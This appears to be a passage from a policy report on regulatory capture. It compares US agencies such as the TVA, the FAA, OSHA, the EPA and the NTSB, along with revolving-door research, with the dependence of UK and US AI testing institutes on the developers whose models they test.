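UK AISI and CAISI are three years old, too young for anyone to have observed a slow change of purpose. Several older American agencies also needed something from the organisations they dealt with, and sociologists, auditors and congressional investigators have studied some of them closely. The Tennessee Valley Authority needed local allies, the Federal Aviation Administration needed labour, two voluntary programmes needed members, and the National Transportation Safety Board needed expertise.

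### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River basin. It is best known for dams and electricity, but Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* lists erosion control, soil restoration, reforestation and small rural industries among its early aims. The farm work required people whom farmers trusted, and the TVA had few. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which already had advisers across the valley. The TVA described this as government from the grass roots.

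Philip Selznick, the sociologist who developed the idea of co-optation, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. He distinguished two ways an organisation brings in outsiders to protect itself from a threat. Formal co-optation gives outsiders a visible position, which may carry little power. A testing institute would be doing this if it put a developer's employee on an advisory panel. Informal co-optation gives powerful outsiders a real say, usually without announcing it. An institute that quietly let a developer strike topics from its test plan would be doing this, and people outside both organisations would find it much harder to detect.

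According to Selznick, the TVA gave the colleges and their allies a real say. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee. The TVA's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency. The colleges worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly served better-off farmers and disliked public ownership of land.

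This affected conservation in two main ways. The TVA at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs, which it could replant with trees or open to the public. Its agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private hands, and the agency moved towards buying as little as it could. Although it had a mission to save soil, the TVA also resisted the work of the federal Soil Conservation Service in the valley, because the Service dealt with farmers directly and competed with the colleges.

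In return, farm leaders defended the TVA in Congress against attacks by private power companies. The agency protected its electricity programme by making a series of concessions to these allies on land and forests, without anyone having to decide to abandon conservation. The staff who managed the alliance gained influence over policy.

Selznick's book became a classic of organisational theory. Ansar (2017), in *The Fate of Ideals in the Real World*, describes it as the story of ideals thwarted by political pressure and notes that it is among the most cited scholarly works in management. But the sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on how organisations defeat democratic ideals and neglected how they achieve them. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis from the 1990s, puts more weight on the conflicts of the New Deal and on "ruthless domination"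 in the agency's early years. President Roosevelt dismissed the TVA's first chairman in 1938 after a long feud among the directors. If that struggle decided which aims survived, political leaders changed the agency more than its dependence on the colleges did. Political direction and dependence on developers could likewise each explain changes at CAISI.

Unlike an AI tester, the TVA was not supposed to judge the colleges, so its history shows how an organisation can give up one aim to protect another, but not how an inspector comes to overlook faults. It still suggests that a tester might keep its work on biological weapons but drop a topic that its partners dislike. A tester might also oppose another agency that could make tougher demands of its partners, as the TVA opposed the Soil Conservation Service. CAISI's task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation looks a little like this,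 but the commerce secretary openly assigned it.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets safety rules. Engineers have to check thousands of drawings, calculations and test results. The FAA has never had enough staff to do it all, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

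The FAA has for decades delegated some of its work to employees of the companies it oversees. It used to appoint individual engineers, who answered to the FAA for their official work. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company runs a unit of its own employees who make findings for the government. These employees represent the FAA, but a Boeing manager decides their pay and promotion.

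The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

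After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the FAA's reliance on Boeing. Business Jet Traveler reported that the committee had documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA.

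Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of the software within four seconds. In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA and had no legal duty to do so. Investigators also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

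Not everyone agreed that delegation was to blame. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff produced the report, and that the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, did not want new laws based on a partisan document. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that the certification system was effective and advised the FAA to improve delegation rather than end it. Government engineers might not have caught the fault. If Boeing kept the simulator result from the FAA, it might have misled a larger FAA staff too.

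Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit, and the company can be fined if its managers interfere with those members. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates the findings on a critical new design feature, it must examine the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind that feature.

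Delegates appear to have still been under pressure in 2025. In May the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five. In September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX that the delegate had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. Two weeks later the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the government's own inspectors. It had taken this power from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The FAA argued that sharing the paperwork would free its inspectors to watch the factory floor.

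The FAA case suggests that compulsory powers may not be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, which would have kept airlines from flying it in the United States. Boeing could not withdraw its aircraft from scrutiny without losing its business. The FAA still missed a fatal flaw because it depended on Boeing's employees to examine the aircraft and report what they found.

UK AISI and CAISI do their own tests, so the comparison applies better to what governments might do next. A government that made testing compulsory without hiring enough testers would have a strong reason to let companies test themselves. The European Union's evaluation unit already has compulsory powers and only 36 people. If it delegated testing, the details of the American reform would be useful, especially who appoints the delegates and whether a manager can punish them.

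### Two programmes that needed volunteers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) both inspect and fine companies under federal law. Both also set up programmes to honour sites that did better than the law required. Unlike enforcement, these programmes depended on companies choosing to join.

The EPA began its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000. Factories and other sites that joined promised to keep improving their environmental records, involve the public and obey the law. Each set itself two to four specific goals over three years. Members received public recognition and a low priority for routine inspections. The EPA called the programme its "gold standard" for partnerships.

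The EPA's inspector general examined a random sample of 40 members of the agency's Performance Track programme. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) reports that only 2 of the 30 members that had completed a three-year cycle met all their commitments. The other 28 most commonly met half. Across the sample, members improved on their chosen goals by an average of 16% from their starting points, although 5 got worse. Programme staff did not independently check members' reports, and the EPA could not tell whether a site that saved water had meanwhile let another kind of pollution rise.

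Of the 35 members in the sample that inspectors had visited, 22 had no compliance problems. The other 13 had more problems than their sector's average on at least one measure. One member in the wider programme had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years. By August 2006 the EPA had expelled 20 sites for failing to submit reports and 25 for inadequate management systems, but it had asked none to leave for breaking environmental law.

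Members valued recognition and collaboration with the EPA more than anything else the programme offered. These benefits are close to what a legitimator provides, and poor performers made them less valuable for every member. An EPA-funded study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash found that a desire for external recognition set members apart, but did not find that they performed better than comparable sites that had never applied.

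The EPA agreed with all the inspector general's recommendations but disputed how the evaluators had judged the programme and how far it had succeeded. Programme staff had a reasonable defence for the missed goals, because they had told members to aim high and never expected most of them to reach every target. That doesn't explain why sites with poor legal records stayed in the programme. A new administration closed it in 2009.

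Since 1982, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have recognised workplaces with good safety systems and exempted them from routine inspections, though inspectors still visit after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA headquarters gave each regional office a target for new sites. Over those six years the targets totalled 1,381, and the regions approved 1,108 sites.

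In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites withdrew, and OSHA put five on conditional status for a year. It let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatal incidents. The other three were still awaiting the end of an investigation. One site kept the programme's top rating although inspectors had cited it for seven serious violations connected with a death.

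The programme also relied on members for much of its information. Among sites where GAO could compare self-reported injury rates with those OSHA found on its visits, 35% had discrepancies. Trained volunteers from other member sites helped with those visits. Some employees told GAO that managers used the injury targets to discourage workers from reporting accidents.

| | Performance Track | VPP |
|---|---|---|
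| Members | 417 in late 2006 | 2,174 in 2008 |
| Members worse than their industry | 13 of 35 on legal compliance, 5 of 27 on toxic releases | 12% on at least one injury rate |
| Response to serious problems | No expulsions for legal violations by August 2006 | 17 of 30 sites with deaths stayed until their next scheduled review |
| Measured effect | 16% average improvement on chosen goals, with no comparison group | No reliable estimate |

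OSHA pointed out that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. But a site needed a low rate to join, so the comparison is weak evidence of what membership did. OSHA had paid for a study of membership's effect, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire, and GAO judged the results unreliable.

By a rough calculation from GAO's figures, about one worker in 100,000 died each year at the federally supervised member sites, compared with four or five nationally. The list of deaths may have been incomplete, and farming and construction push up the national rate. Even so, these figures are not evidence that the sites were unusually dangerous. GAO criticised OSHA for continuing to honour sites after it had reason to doubt them.

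OSHA generally accepted GAO's recommendations. The Department of Labor announced an evaluation of the programme, and Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, ordered regional offices to change how they ran it. The members' association also supported the recommendations. EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* reports that GAO had been more favourable to the programme in 2004, when employers and employees at nine sites told it that injuries had fallen and relations had improved.

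The changes did not solve the problem. Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or citations for violating safety standards. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, OSHA's policy let a site with above-average injury rates stay in the program for up to six years. The same office's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) found that OSHA still could not properly track deaths among contract workers at member sites.

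These programmes are the closest of the four cases to voluntary testing. Their staff worked for agencies with strong legal powers but needed companies to sign up and stay. Expelling a company would have shrunk a programme and might have discouraged other applicants. OSHA's recruitment targets strengthened the incentive to keep companies, because regions got credit for adding sites but not for removing them.

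But the auditors did not establish that fear of losing members caused the leniency. Poor records and too few staff could also explain it, and several of OSHA's regional managers said they lacked the resources for further growth. OSHA and the EPA were also giving awards, whereas UK AISI refuses to certify anything. The clearest lesson for AI testers is that their measure of success should depend on what the tests find. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, like OSHA's count of member sites, grows with cooperation regardless of the results. A count of serious flaws found, and of those still unfixed at release, would reward testers for being strict.

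### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) depends heavily on industry but has kept a reputation for independence. It investigates every civil air crash in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Like the AI testers, it cannot make rules. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which regulators and companies may ignore.

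An airliner is too complicated for the roughly 400 staff of the US National Transportation Safety Board to understand without help. Its investigators therefore form groups that include engineers from the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, an arrangement called the party system. This means that a company that may have caused a crash helps establish the facts about it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that Congress created the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent of the department in 1974, because investigators might have to criticise the department's own oversight. The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can also subpoena evidence.

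Companies take part in NTSB investigations only to collect facts, and lawyers may not take part. The board's staff do the analysis alone, and its members debate the final report in public. NTSB's *The Party System* adds that companies may propose findings, but these go into a public file, so anyone can compare Boeing's proposed findings with the board's own.

After TWA flight 800 crashed in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, investigators suspected that heat had made the vapour in the Boeing 747's central fuel tank explosive. They asked Boeing for any information it had on the subject. The company's airliner division replied that it had no data on heat building up in that tank, but its military division had studied the same problem for the Air Force in 1980.

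According to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a librarian clearing out a Boeing building in Oklahoma found the study in December 1997, and the company passed it to the Air Force, which owned it. The board first heard of it at a meeting in March 1999 and obtained the full text in June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened. Boeing blamed an incomplete search of its records. The board's chairman said having the study in 1996 would have saved valuable time, and that it might also have helped after a 737 exploded in Manila in 1990. Boeing (1999) quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, who had requested the inquiry, as saying investigators found no evidence of a conspiracy to withhold the study.

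The board could demand documents, but that power was little use for a study that neither it nor the people it asked knew existed. The missing study did not stop the board from reaching an unwelcome conclusion, however. It had already recommended changes to fuel tanks in December 1996, and its final report named the 747's design, with heat sources beneath the tank, as a contributing factor.

The board asked RAND, a research organisation, to review its air crash investigations. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system usually worked well but had "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation, or appear to. They also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities threatened the board's ability to lead. Flight International reported that the study called the board "insular" for not using experts at other agencies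 and universities. RAND wanted such experts to join investigations as full participants. Seven years later, the Congressional Research Service reported that outside experts still mostly played a supporting role.

People who know the system disagree about how serious the conflict is. In Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), a former NTSB investigator said company representatives stalled or made misleading statements "all the time". Norman Mineta, who had chaired the House aviation subcommittee, replied that the conflicts balance each other, because a manufacturer would like to blame the pilots, the pilots' union would like to blame the aircraft, and each will point out what the other leaves out.

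The investigation of American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001, illustrates both views. A former chair of the board said that American and the aircraft's maker, Airbus, had lobbied its members intensely. The board then voted to list the rudder system's design ahead of the airline's pilot training among the causes, reversing the order its staff had proposed. Two members objected in writing. The chair maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations but never changed a result. The vote helped one company and hurt the other, so it is hard to see as deference to industry in general. Outsiders know of the disagreement because the board publishes its dissents.

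The board has also shown that it can investigate without a company's goodwill. In June 2024, while the board was investigating how a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing gave reporters details that the board had not released. The board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena any records it needed. Losing access was a punishment because Boeing wanted to know what the investigators were learning. An AI institute has no comparable sanction, because a developer might welcome its refusal to test the next model.

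The National Transportation Safety Board's independence from companies has not fully protected it from politicians. President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended. A law like the board's might therefore protect CAISI less than the board's history suggests.

Accident investigation is also easier to keep independent than early testing. A crash is public, and investigators usually have wreckage that the manufacturer doesn't control. A tester examining an unreleased model sees only what the developer supplies, and no airline or union is there to contradict the developer. An institute could invite independent scientists to try to provide that check, as RAND wanted the board to do, but a developer could refuse to share trade secrets with them. Without a new law, an institute could still publish the developer's written comments beside its own report if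 the developer agreed in advance.

### Access, expertise and labour

The agencies depended on others in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

| Body | What it needed most | What it could compel | Main failure on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | Local support and field staff | Nothing from the colleges | It gave up some conservation aims |
| FAA | Labour | Data and tests, as a condition of certification | It missed what Boeing's staff knew |
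| EPA and OSHA programmes | Willing members | Compliance with the law, but not membership | They kept honouring some poor performers |
| NTSB | Expertise | Documents and testimony | It got a relevant study three years late |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Access to unreleased models | Nothing from developers | No proven case of withholding a finding to keep access |

A company can cut off an agency's access overnight, but a legal right to access would remove much of that threat. Expertise is harder to compel, because an engineer under subpoena can still leave out a problem that nobody has asked about. The best protection is another expert who understands the system and doesn't work for the company. Fixing a shortage of labour mainly takes money, although hiring and training take years. Dependence on a company's labour may also be the hardest kind to notice, because the agency keeps all its formal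 powers while it gradually sees less of the work.

AI testers depend on developers mostly for access, but also for engineers and servers. Much like the NTSB with the 1980 study, an institute with a right to demand models could insist on anything it knew to ask for. Without enough staff, its position might be closer to the FAA's.

These histories show several ways that relying on an industry can weaken oversight, but they do not directly test whether an examiner softens its findings to keep its access. None of the agencies faced quite the threat that the theory of access dependence describes. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without giving the FAA access to it, and it could not lawfully defy an NTSB subpoena. The voluntary programmes come closest, but the EPA and OSHA would have kept inspecting even if every member had left.

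### The selection problem

Researchers and legislators mostly study an agency after something has gone wrong. The House committee spent 18 months examining Boeing's delegates because 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. The 2017 audit of OSHA's programme also followed a problem, in this case a hotline complaint about regional officials.

Case histories chosen because an agency failed can make dependence on industry look more harmful than it is. Suppose 100 agencies rely heavily on industry and 50 do not, and one in ten of each group fails badly. Investigators would write up 15 failures and find heavy reliance in 10 of them. Readers might conclude that reliance causes failure, even though the risk was the same in both groups. To see that the risk was the same, they would also need to know about the 135 agencies that nobody investigated.

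Including the NTSB does not correct for the bias of choosing agencies known for their failures, because people study it for its success. It also differs from the other agencies in several ways at once. Its statute, subpoena power, public meetings or the visibility of air crashes could each explain its record.

The problem is smaller in some of the audits. The EPA's inspector general found that most members outperformed their sectors and a sizeable minority did not. It sampled 40 members at random, so this is a fair estimate for the whole programme at that time. GAO, however, chose its 30 sites because workers had died there, so they show how OSHA responded to a death but not how well a typical member protected its workers.

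A better comparison would choose agencies by how they obtain access before looking at their records. The study of 96 Australian regulators behind *Responsive Regulation* was somewhat similar because it covered agencies whether or not they had been in the news. For AI testing, researchers could list every public body that examines products with the maker's consent, match each with one that can compel access, and count how often each publishes a result the maker dislikes.

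## Studies of the revolving door and staff moves in AI testing

Researchers who study the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it oversees, can avoid much of this selection problem. They can follow hundreds of officials for years, most of them never accused of wrongdoing, and compare how they treated different companies. Their work also suggests another reason a tester might accommodate developers. A tester who hopes to work for Google DeepMind may go easy on its models even if the law guarantees access to them.

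### How past and future jobs could affect a tester

A government tester who hopes to work for an AI company in two years might soften a report that finds the company's new model unusually good at writing malware. Economists call this idea the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. The tester and the company don't need to make a deal or even talk, because the tester knows the company will see the report and who wrote it.

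A tester who hopes to join a company might instead work harder. If companies hire former officials mainly for their expertise, finding flaws that everyone else missed is a good way to get hired. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) discusses a less flattering version, "regulatory schooling", in which officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

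A tester's previous job could matter too, because someone who has spent five years at an AI company may share its staff's views about which risks are serious and which critics are worth listening to. This form of the cultural capture that Kwak described could affect even a tester who has no wish to go back. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to be inconclusive and turned to the agency's senior leaders instead. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises the worry about SEC division heads as one of cultural bias.

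These explanations predict different behaviour. An official who trades favours should be lenient towards a particular company, probably more so as the move approaches. An official who wants to show off expertise should do better work on every company. An official who shares the industry's outlook should be lenient from the first day, perhaps towards the whole industry.

### Evidence that officials favour future employers

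The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Many of its examiners, who decide whether to grant patents, leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

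Patent examiners who left the patent office had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications, and it amounts to about eight more grants per 100 applications. Examiners could not easily have picked good applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random.

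A friendly examiner might simply have liked a firm's work and joined it for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that the prospect of a job came first. They found that:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have found work.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
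- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university. Those who stayed at the office did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the inventions were less important.

Some doubt remains because an examiner and a firm might suit each other in ways the data do not capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit agreements. The patent office is an extreme setting in that junior examiners decide most cases with little real supervision. Many people work on an institute's report on an AI model, so one tester hoping for a job with the developer would probably have less influence.

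Credit analysts show a similar pattern. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later join companies they rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The analysts worked for private agencies, so the result may not carry over to civil servants.

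### Evidence that strictness helps a career

SEC lawyers who later moved to private practice do not seem to have been soft on the companies they sued. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

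The lawyers who left were at least as tough as their colleagues, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases were tougher. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm more specialised than three-quarters of the others had 28% higher damages and were about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings, and about 7% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Firms that defend clients against the SEC presumably want lawyers who know how to win such cases.

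On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington who went on to specialist firms, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. A more serious weakness is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had decided to bring. If a lawyer did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation early, the case would not be in the data. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point to The New York Times, noting that former SEC staff contacted their old colleagues long before cases reached litigation.

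The same gap would matter a great deal in AI testing, because a study of published reports would miss a tester who left a dangerous ability off the test plan.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found evidence for both hypotheses at Moody's, a large credit rating agency. The data cover 245 analysts and 24,406 ratings of securities that banks had assembled from loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings.

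An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to join a prestigious bank. The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts more accurate. Kempf studied periods when an analyst's chances of being hired rose for outside reasons, such as a sudden increase in banks' demand for staff, and estimated that a one standard deviation rise in those chances improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

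But an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's securities was also more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in the analysts' last year at Moody's. Kempf compared analysts only with one another, so the study does not show that any of them were accurate enough. The study period ends in a financial crisis that inflated ratings contributed to.

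Research on bank regulators provides weaker evidence. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. More regulators left for banks in periods of intense enforcement, and even more people joined the agencies. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left for banks in those periods. The pattern instead fits the idea that experience of tough regulation is worth money. However, the study compares staff flows with overall enforcement rather than with what individual regulators did, and Lucca and colleagues call this part of their evidence somewhat naive. People who post a CV online may also differ from those who don't.

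### Why the studies disagree

In a 2017 draft of the Moody's study, Kempf suggested that these results conflict because researchers examine different decisions. They tend to find leniency when they look at how an official treated a future employer, and strictness or no effect when they look at the official's work as a whole.

| Study | People studied | Measured treatment of the actual future employer? | Main result |
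|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners, about 1 million applications | Yes | Leniency |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit analysts | Yes | Leniency |
| Kempf | 245 credit analysts | Both ways | Better work overall, with some favours to future employers |
| deHaan and colleagues | 336 SEC lawyers | Mostly not | Strictness, with exceptions |
| Lucca and colleagues | About 34,000 bank regulators | No | More departures when enforcement is intense |

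An official can therefore be better than average at the job and still favour one company. According to the 2017 draft, favours probably mattered less than accuracy at Moody's, because analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank they were not rating as one they were. AI testers have fewer employers to choose from. UK AISI tests models from most of the leading developers, so a tester who wants to work at one of them will probably join a company whose models the institute has examined, and researchers have found leniency under these conditions.

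On the other hand, AI companies need people who can break their models. A tester who finds a way round a developer's safeguards and reports it privately has already shown the company a skill it hires for. Publishing the flaw as well would do little more to prove that skill, and may annoy the people who do the hiring. The revolving door could therefore encourage testers to look harder for flaws but make them more cautious about publishing what they find. An institute whose staff behaved this way would be a good partner to developers but would tell the public less than it knew.

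### Inspectors who came from the industry

Studying Australian nursing-home inspectors offers a way to separate the effects of past jobs from those of future jobs. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite identified three attitudes often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and not being tough about enforcement. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others.

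Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. The other two captured attitudes were linked to hoping for a future industry job, not to having held one. But neither captured attitudes nor career histories explained much about how toughly inspectors actually enforced the rules. Tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's character, and that restricting moves to and from industry is a flawed policy.

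The SEC study also found no systematic difference between lawyers hired from private firms and other lawyers, although it had career histories for only 195 lawyer-case pairs. So the evidence that industry recruits are lenient is fairly thin, and most of it concerns their attitudes. But these studies mainly examined how officials applied existing standards. AI testers still have to decide what to test for, and an outlook shared with industry could affect that choice more than it affects a nursing-home inspection that follows a checklist.

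### What a count of moves leaves out

Critics of the revolving door often count how many officials have gone to work for industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad did this for 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 of the 55 had left the agency and 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for drug companies. The Hospitalist notes that Bien and Prasad could not identify every reviewer's later job, so the true number may be higher.

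Prasad worried that the prospect of such a job might make reviewers more agreeable. But the analysis found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, which also quotes an FDA spokesperson saying the agency has numerous policies to guard against conflicts. The study did not compare the 15's judgments of drugs with their colleagues' judgments. Companies could have hired the most lenient reviewers, the most skilled, or those who wanted to stay in the only industry that needed their training, and the count would have been the same.

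Counting staff moves can also miss bias. Patent examiners were generous to firms that never hired them but were near the one that later did, so the hope of a job may influence many more decisions than the number of moves suggests. If 20 testers hope to join a developer and it hires one, the count is one, although all 20 had a reason to please the company.

The influence can also begin after someone leaves government, when a company uses their contacts. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined the careers of 1.9 million people in senior corporate jobs and found a former American regulator at one in three public companies. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one. The fines may have fallen because the companies behaved better on good advice or because they talked their way out of penalties.

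### Staff moves at the AI testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited openly from the companies it tests. The institute says its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its two research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other research director, Chris Summerfield, runs a laboratory at Oxford. The director and the chair both have backgrounds in technology investment, and the technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofits.

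An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the institute win companies' trust. Its author holds a Google-funded policy fellowship, so the account is a friendly one, but it is plausible because engineers may well be more willing to explain a model's weaknesses to a former colleague. That trust could improve the tests but also make publishing the results more awkward.

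People have also left for the industry. CEPA mentions Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its Beneficial Deployments team, which promotes uses of AI in fields such as health and education.

Under Kelly, the institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic and, less than a month before Kelly left, published its unflattering hijacking study of an Anthropic model. Neither is good evidence of what Kelly wanted at the time, though the agreement could be read as a favour and the study as a sign of independence. The institute then had agreements with only two developers, so almost any director who moved to a leading AI company would have looked conflicted.

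### Turnover at CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns's past job at Anthropic seems to have ended his appointment as director of CAISI, a post he left in April 2026 after less than a week. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relays a Washington Post report that the administration pushed Burns out because of that connection while it was fighting with the company.

If that report is right, the administration was probably concerned about Burns's tie to Anthropic rather than the revolving door in general. A rule against conflicts of interest would have kept Burns away from decisions about Anthropic, or excluded people from every AI company. Removing a director because the government is quarrelling with the director's former employer makes the tester more dependent on politicians, and may lead its staff to think that a good relationship with a company the government dislikes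 is dangerous.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall led CAISI when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported Fall's departure in July. Officials gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

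The center's directors may not have been fully in charge. Reuters, again citing The Information, reported in October that Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office asked developers in September to hold new models back from Britain. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

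This turnover fits the political explanation for CAISI's changes better than it fits a gradual drift towards developers. It could still help developers indirectly, because a body that keeps losing its leaders has more trouble keeping skilled staff or standing by unwelcome findings.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when he agreed to join Anthropic in 2026. ARIA funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. The episode shows how British officials handle this kind of conflict of interest, but it is not evidence about test results because ARIA does not test models for the government.

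McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, described the events in a letter to the Commons science committee. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code for board members of public bodies and agreed in August that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to help the company. The public learned of the new job on 2 September.

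Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister in a letter published by the House of Commons. She called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that keeping both jobs created a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

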